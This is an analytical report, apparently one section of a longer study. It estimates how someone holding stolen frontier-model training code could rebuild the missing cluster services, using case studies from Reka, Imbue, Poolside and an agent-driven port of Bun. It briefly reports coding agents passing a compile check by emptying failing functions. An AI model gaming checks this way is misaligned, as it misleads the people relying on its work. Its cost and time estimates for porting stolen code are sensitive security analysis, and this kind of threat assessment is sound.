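By Tay's account, Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year. The company's own tests are consistent with this. The April 2024 version of Flash scored 75.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Gemini Pro 1.0 scored 71.8. On grade-school mathematics, Flash scored 85.8 and Gemini Pro 86.5. Human raters in a blind comparison put Flash about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Core was also ranked on a public leaderboard that Reka didn't run, which is a more independent check. It entered in seventh place in May 2024, according to Tay's *Returning to Google DeepMind*.

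Latent Space reports that Reka had about 20 employees, three to five of whom worked on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Tay later put the technical staff at fewer than 15. The team used a great deal of public software, so when Tay writes that Reka built "everything from scratch", he must mean that it started without a previous employer's code or systems.

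Reka's timeline doesn't show how long the infrastructure took:

- **April 2023:** Tay had left Google. For much of the year, Reka had about 500 A100s while it waited for H100s.
- **October 2023:** The company gave selected users a prototype.
- **Mid-December 2023:** More than 90% of its eventual computing power began to come online.
- **February 2024:** Reka released Flash to the public.
- **April 2024:** Reka released Core.

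About ten months passed between Tay's departure and the release of Flash, and the company spent more than eight of them waiting for most of its chips. It also had to hire people, filter about 5 trillion tokens of text for Flash, and build software for running models and collecting human ratings, but the engineers could do much of this while they waited. Tay wrote in early 2024 that they had built many of the tools in "the past couple of months", which suggests some of the work began only when the new clusters arrived and started to fail. Neither he nor the technical report gives the hours spent on each task, so the time spent on infrastructure is unclear.

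The figures do allow a rough ceiling on the pre-training team's effort. If three to five people had worked full-time for all ten months, the total would be

3 × 10 = 30 to 5 × 10 = 50 person-months.

That would cover all their work, including designing and training the models, so infrastructure must have taken only part of it. Colleagues outside the pre-training team may also have helped with the infrastructure. Even so, a few people seem to have built Reka's replacement services over months, for clusters of hundreds to about 2,000 chips.

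### Expertise without code, and code without expertise

Reka is an imperfect comparison for a thief because it had people who knew how to train models but none of Google's internal code, while a thief might have the code without such people. This difference matters more for choosing how to train a model than for keeping a cluster running.

Reka's researchers used their experience to skip many trial runs. A large lab usually tests ideas on small models, then retests the best ones on progressively larger models. Reka could run only a few of these tests, so its researchers often changed several things at once and trusted their judgement. Stolen code would give a thief some of the same benefit, because it contains settings that a lab has already tested. But Tay warns that differences in infrastructure and data can change the results even for people who have trained strong models before. Someone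 without that experience could copy every setting and still not know which one to adjust when training went badly.

Tay's experience helped him less with cluster services. At Google he had relied on the company's own, and he had to learn about GPUs, PyTorch and unreliable providers after he left. Some colleagues may have known more, but his account suggests that a capable team can learn this work on the job. A thief with competent engineers could probably do the same, even if none of them had worked at a frontier lab.

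The thief would have a harder job than Reka in one respect. Reka chose training code that suited its staff and hardware, but a thief who wants to run the original program has to make new services work with code written for another lab's services.

Reka is also a success story told mainly by its own staff. Start-ups that spent their money on broken clusters and never trained a good model had less reason to publish an account, so a typical team might take longer than Reka did. Tay still valued Google's services after using Reka's tools. He returned to Google after about a year and a half, and wrote in *2025 introspections* that he was happy to be back on TPUs and "this legendary infrastructure".

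A former employee who also took the code would know what the program was supposed to do and which settings mattered, and could build on Reka's approach to the missing services. But if they had worked only on models, as Tay had, they might know the training code well and still have little idea how the lab's scheduler or fault detection worked.

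## Rebuilding the services with public software and coding agents

Reka's engineers assembled their own services in 2023, mostly from public tools. Other companies have since described similar work on clusters of 4,000 to 10,000 GPUs, and one published many of the programs it wrote. A thief could start with this software. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, could do part of the remaining work.

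### Public replacements, service by service

Imbue, a small American AI company, trained a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 on machines that arrived without an operating system. *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how Imbue's engineers prepared a cluster of 511 machines with 4,088 H100 GPUs. They packaged programs in Docker containers, collected measurements with Prometheus and displayed them in Grafana. All three tools are publicly available, as is Kraken, which let the machines copy container images from one another. This avoids the kind of bottleneck that stopped ByteDance's job when 252 machines requested the same package at once.

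Poolside, which trains models to write software, runs a larger cluster of 10,000 H200 GPUs. *The hidden engineering behind foundation model building* (Rowell and Kant, 2025) describes Poolside's "Model Factory", a set of programs for preparing data and training and testing models. Kubernetes schedules all of these programs. Poolside decided a scheduler like Slurm wasn't enough because the company's jobs depend on one another. For example, testing a half-trained model requires a new checkpoint and other machines ready to run it. A thief who wants a single training run could do without these links and use Slurm, as the OPT-175B team did.

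The table lists public replacements for each service and the work they would leave to a thief.

| Service | What a lab's code may assume | Public replacement | Use on a large cluster | What remains to be written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Every import leads to a directory in the monorepo | Bazel, Docker | Imbue: Docker on 511 machines | Substitutes for missing internal libraries |
| Scheduling | A private library starts all the machines and tells each where the others are | Kubernetes, Slurm | Rowell and Kant: Kubernetes for 10,000 GPUs | Launch programs, rules for placing jobs |
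| Storage | Internal paths work, and storage keeps up with the whole cluster | Ceph, 3FS | DeepSeek: 3FS on 180 storage machines | New paths, local copies of busy files, tuning |
| Checkpointing | A private storage client saves quickly | PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint | Imbue: automatic restarts from checkpoints, with an unnamed library | New save and load calls, a suitable interval |
| Fault detection | Something outside the job replaces bad machines | Imbue's health checks, NVIDIA's resiliency software, torchft | Imbue: its own checks on 511 machines | Thresholds for the new hardware, a search for GPUs that compute wrong values |
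| Monitoring | Another system collects the measurements | Prometheus, Grafana | Rowell and Kant: Grafana for 10,000 GPUs | Dashboards, alerts, substitutes for live settings |

Developers can already build public training programs without a company's monorepo. AMD's *Bare-metal installation* explains how to build all of AMD's training software from source, with the same components and versions as its ready-made container. A thief could follow a guide like this for the public parts of a stolen program, but not for its internal libraries.

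Even with public tools, Imbue had to write part of its storage system. It kept files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the cluster's outside connection carried about 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) per second. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. If all 511 machines had downloaded a full copy through that connection, it would have taken

511 × 140 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 57,000 seconds, or about 16 hours.

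Machines often need only their own share of the model, but training data has to come through the same connection. Imbue's engineers therefore built a file system inside the cluster that stored three copies of each file on different machines. A thief who rented GPUs from one company and kept data with another could need a similar file system.

PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint library lets each process save its share of a model in parallel and can reload the shares on a different number of GPUs. At Reka, Tay had to write his own converter for a similar purpose. The thief would still have to change the stolen program's save and load calls and convert any stolen checkpoint from the lab's format.

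Two public packages handle some failures inside a running job. PyTorch's torchft lets the other copies of a model continue training when a machine running one copy fails. NVIDIA's resiliency software can detect hung processes and restart them without sending the job back to the scheduler. AWS's *Tutorials* include a recipe for training on rented clusters without reloading a checkpoint after a failure, which AWS calls "checkpointless training". The recipe adjusts an already trained model, which is much less demanding than training a frontier model from scratch.

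The thief would also need a way to decide which machines are fit to use. Imbue wrote health checks that look for missing GPUs, memory errors, full disks, slow connections and outdated firmware, and that give a single yes-or-no result for each machine. It published most of them, leaving out two tied to its Dell machines. In its introduction to the project, Imbue called its infrastructure scripts a "critical (and often undisclosed)" part of training very large models. The published checks also don't test for GPUs that silently return wrong results, the fault ByteDance found hardest to catch.

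### Code written for rented clusters

Training code from a lab that rents its clusters may be easier to move than Google's or Meta's. Cloud companies rent the same machines and storage to many customers, so a thief could rent them too. The lab usually can't change the provider's storage or network to suit its training program. The lab also has a commercial reason to avoid depending on one provider, because it may need to add a second or switch to a cheaper one.

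Some public training programs depend very little on a particular cluster. AWS publishes one that trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a rented Slurm cluster. After installing the required software, a user has to change the data paths in a launch script. But AWS wrote this program for outside users, and a lab's private code has probably never had to run for anyone outside the lab.

Poolside defines its cluster setup in code. It manages the cluster with Terraform and installs the Factory's programs on it with Helm, both public tools. Someone who copied the setup code along with the training code would have instructions for recreating many of the services. A copy of Google's training directories would probably contain nothing comparable, because other teams run Borg and Colossus for the whole company.

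But Poolside's code also sends training measurements to Neptune, a commercial service, so a thief would have to remove or replace those calls. Rowell and Kant also write that Titan, the training library, sits deep inside Atlas, the company's software for running finished models. A thief who took only Titan's directory might not be able to build it.

The evidence on OpenAI, which has trained on rented Microsoft machines, is mixed. *GPT-4.5*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, quotes an April 2025 discussion in which OpenAI staff described training that model. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said OpenAI had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough computing power. Code that already runs on several clusters is less likely to depend on a particular network or storage system. OpenAI also wrote most of its GPU routines in Triton, a public language,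 and used ordinary PyTorch operations for much of the rest.

On the other hand, OpenAI's staff mentioned a monorepo and "a lot of systems" for telling hardware faults from corrupted data and bugs in the code. Tootoonchian wanted OpenAI to design its next fault-tolerance system together with the training program, which would make the two harder to separate. Anthropic, which rents from Amazon and Google, doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of its training clusters. A lab that rents machines can still write its own scheduler and storage layer to run on them, so either company's code could be hard to move.

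### How long other companies took

xAI built its first training software in 2023. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), it used Kubernetes, JAX and the programming language Rust, and wrote its own systems to identify failures and respond to them automatically. The company developed Grok-1 in four months and also trained a smaller prototype along the way. It may have started on the infrastructure earlier. The size of the cluster is unclear, because one passage of the announcement describes training on tens of thousands of GPUs and another presents this as the next step.

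Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published when the model was released that April, reports a more recent rebuild of the company's "pretraining stack" over nine months, with improvements to the model's architecture, the optimization method and the choice of data. None of these is a cluster service. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a broader claim in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026): "New infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines." He didn't say whether the new infrastructure replaced MAST or Tectonic.

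| Company | People | Time | Scale | What existed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue | "Small team", with help from suppliers | "A few months", including training the model | 4,088 H100s | Bare machines and public software |
| xAI | "Small team" | Four months for Grok-1 | Unclear | Kubernetes and JAX |
| Rowell and Kant (Poolside) | Not stated | Not stated | 10,000 H200s | An earlier process with more manual work |
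| Meta | Not stated | Nine months | Not stated | Meta's data centres, and its experience with Llama |

Imbue is the best comparison for a thief because it started with the least and described its work in the most detail. Its experience suggests that a small team can build adequate services for about 4,000 GPUs in months. Meta's nine-month effort is much weaker evidence because the company was designing a new model and already had working clusters. Meta could also have moved faster or slower than a thief for reasons unrelated to its services.

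Imbue's engineers worked out some of the same methods that ByteDance's did. To find a faulty machine among 48, they ran smaller jobs on two different groupings of the machines, much as ByteRobust does. They also fixed slowdowns caused by processes clearing unused memory at different times. A competent team can apparently work out such methods without a lab's private code, although Imbue's health checks were less thorough in the first few months and the team often couldn't tell which machine had caused a failure.

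Much of Imbue's work was physical. About 10% of the machines failed to start. In about a quarter of them, somebody had to reseat internal cables. The top level of the network had been planned wrongly, which left eight separate networks instead of one. Staff from the data centre and Dell helped fix these problems. A buyer who obtained GPUs through middlemen to get around export controls might not get that help, and software wouldn't make up for it.

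Like Reka, these companies could choose a training program that suited their services. A thief running stolen code couldn't choose the program, but it would already have trained a frontier model, and the thief could spend more time working on the cluster.

Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, guessed in OpenAI's April 2025 discussion that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 with the company's newer systems and knowledge. His estimate assumes that the services already exist, since the team would use a stack that many colleagues had built and maintained. It is therefore little help in judging how many people a thief would need to replace that stack. It is more relevant to a rival lab that already has its own, where a few engineers might be able to train a model with a stolen method.

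### A large program ported in 11 days

Coding agents have become much more capable since Imbue and xAI built their first clusters. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used them to translate Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from Zig to Rust. Bun's main code was 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated it between 3 and 14 May 2026. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used an unreleased model for much of the work.

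Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then had it write a guide from the discussion. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, initially reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them among themselves. Once the program could start, they worked through its failing tests in the same way. Two days after the first run on Bun's automated test system, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the translation into the main codebase when every test passed on all six platforms.

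The agents' work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. On that estimate, the port took about a thirty-third of the elapsed time and a hundredth of the engineers' time:

3 × 365 ÷ 11 ≈ 100.

Nobody did the work by hand for comparison, so these ratios are only as reliable as his estimate. But the result works outside a demonstration. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which indicates that Claude Code includes the new version of Bun.

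Moving stolen training code would involve many similar translations. Agents could replace calls to a private scheduler with calls to Kubernetes, find every internal file path, and write simple substitutes for missing libraries. They could check much of this quickly by seeing whether the program builds and starts. Agents might finish in days what would take a few engineers weeks.

The cost of writing new services also looks small. ByteRobust, ByteDance's fault-handling system, has about 40,000 lines in its main parts. At Bun's cost per line, a version of that size would come to

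$165,000 ÷ 535,496 × 40,000 ≈ $12,000.

The cost would probably be higher, because the agents that ported Bun had its complete source code to translate, while a thief without ByteRobust's source would have only ByteDance's published descriptions. But even ten times this amount would be minor for anyone who can pay for thousands of GPUs.

A thief might not want to give stolen code to a commercial agent, because the company that runs it could notice. They could run a public model on their own machines instead, possibly with worse results.

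### Faults that appear only on a large cluster

Bun was unusually well suited to agents because its test suite didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The agents could run them automatically, as often as necessary, to find which parts still failed. A stolen repository might include tests for the training program, but some of them could need the lab's own services to run. It would be less likely to include tests for services that another team maintains.

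Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions. If agents did this to stolen training code, emptying a monitoring function would be harmless, but emptying the function that saves checkpoints could ruin a long run.

The finished port still had 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version didn't have. One came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests missed the fault because they didn't use enough files. Replacement cluster services could have many similar limits, and the thief might not discover them until a run reached thousands of GPUs.

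Imbue found several hardware faults that a test on one component would have missed. Some machines had voltage problems, but only when their GPUs, network cards, processors, memory and disks were all working at full capacity, which typically happened only during real training. Many network connections seemed sound until engineers sent data through them. A test for random stalls in communication between machines could take 12 to 24 hours to find a problem.

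Tests like these use up expensive machines. If engineers ran the shortest version of that test on all 4,088 GPUs, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost

4,088 × 12 × $2 ≈ $98,000.

Two such tests would cost more than the agents' work on all of Bun. Imbue normally ran this test only on new or suspect machines, which is much cheaper. But a thief who needed to know whether the storage or scheduler could handle the full cluster would have to test on all of it, and 64 agents couldn't each have a cluster. They would have to take turns, or share a single test and risk interfering with one another. Even on one machine, the first agents working on Bun disrupted one another's files within minutes.

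Engineers can imitate some large-cluster failures on a few machines by killing processes, slowing network links or filling disks. They can then check that the job restarts from the right checkpoint. Agents could write and repeat hundreds of these tests, which would find many mistakes in the restart code. But a test on a few machines wouldn't have exposed the storage problem that delayed startup on the Korean cluster, and it couldn't detect a faulty GPU in a machine it didn't use. The faults that small tests miss also waste the most compute, because the compute lost to slow recovery grows with scale.

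Agents might also speed up diagnosis. After a hang, Imbue's engineers often had to work out which machines had failed to produce a log message, and an agent could check hundreds of logs for the missing message faster than a person could. It could also suggest the next test. But it couldn't reseat a cable, and it would have to wait for a rare fault to recur before confirming the cause.

In one 2026 case, coding agents may have helped write software for training on a very large cluster. Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs* relays posts from May in which Elon Musk said the software, written mostly in C, was close to finished. gentic.news reports that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it with its coding agent, Grok Build, to replace JAX. Both sources are weak, and neither gives the agent's share of the work or the number of engineers. Even if the reports are accurate,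 xAI's engineers had the cluster to test on and knew what they wanted the software to do.

The xAI project would also make stolen code harder to move to different hardware. A thief could download JAX, which is public, and run stolen code written for it on many kinds of hardware. A lab that replaces JAX with its own software for one type of GPU and network card makes its training code more dependent on that hardware. If coding agents make custom software cheap enough, more labs might do the same, which would make stolen code harder to adapt even though agents also help thieves adapt it.

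### From written code to working services

Faster coding doesn't shorten a project by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who used all three kinds of tool in the study (automatic completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) produced far more code, but the increase shrank at each later stage:

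| Measure of output | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. The study wasn't an experiment, so developers who adopted the tools may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. It also excludes software that companies use only internally, the kind a thief would be writing.

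A thief could skip some of the work that slows down ordinary developers, such as supporting users, tidying code and having it reviewed. However, a thief would have to test on a large cluster and wait for hardware repairs, which most of the developers in the study probably didn't have to do. The 30% increase could therefore be too low or too high for a thief.

Suppose that replacing a lab's services would take six months without agents (an invented figure). If agents speeded up the whole job as much as Sumner thinks they did for Bun, it would take less than a week. If they speeded it up in line with the increase in commits, it would take

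6 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1 months,

and in line with the increase in releases,

6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 4.6 months.

These aren't forecasts, because a developer's output isn't the same as the speed of one project. Within this range, launch programs and missing libraries are probably most like Bun, since agents can find out in minutes whether their changes worked. Storage and fault detection are probably more like the releases, because a team may have to run the cluster for weeks before it knows whether the new services are good enough.
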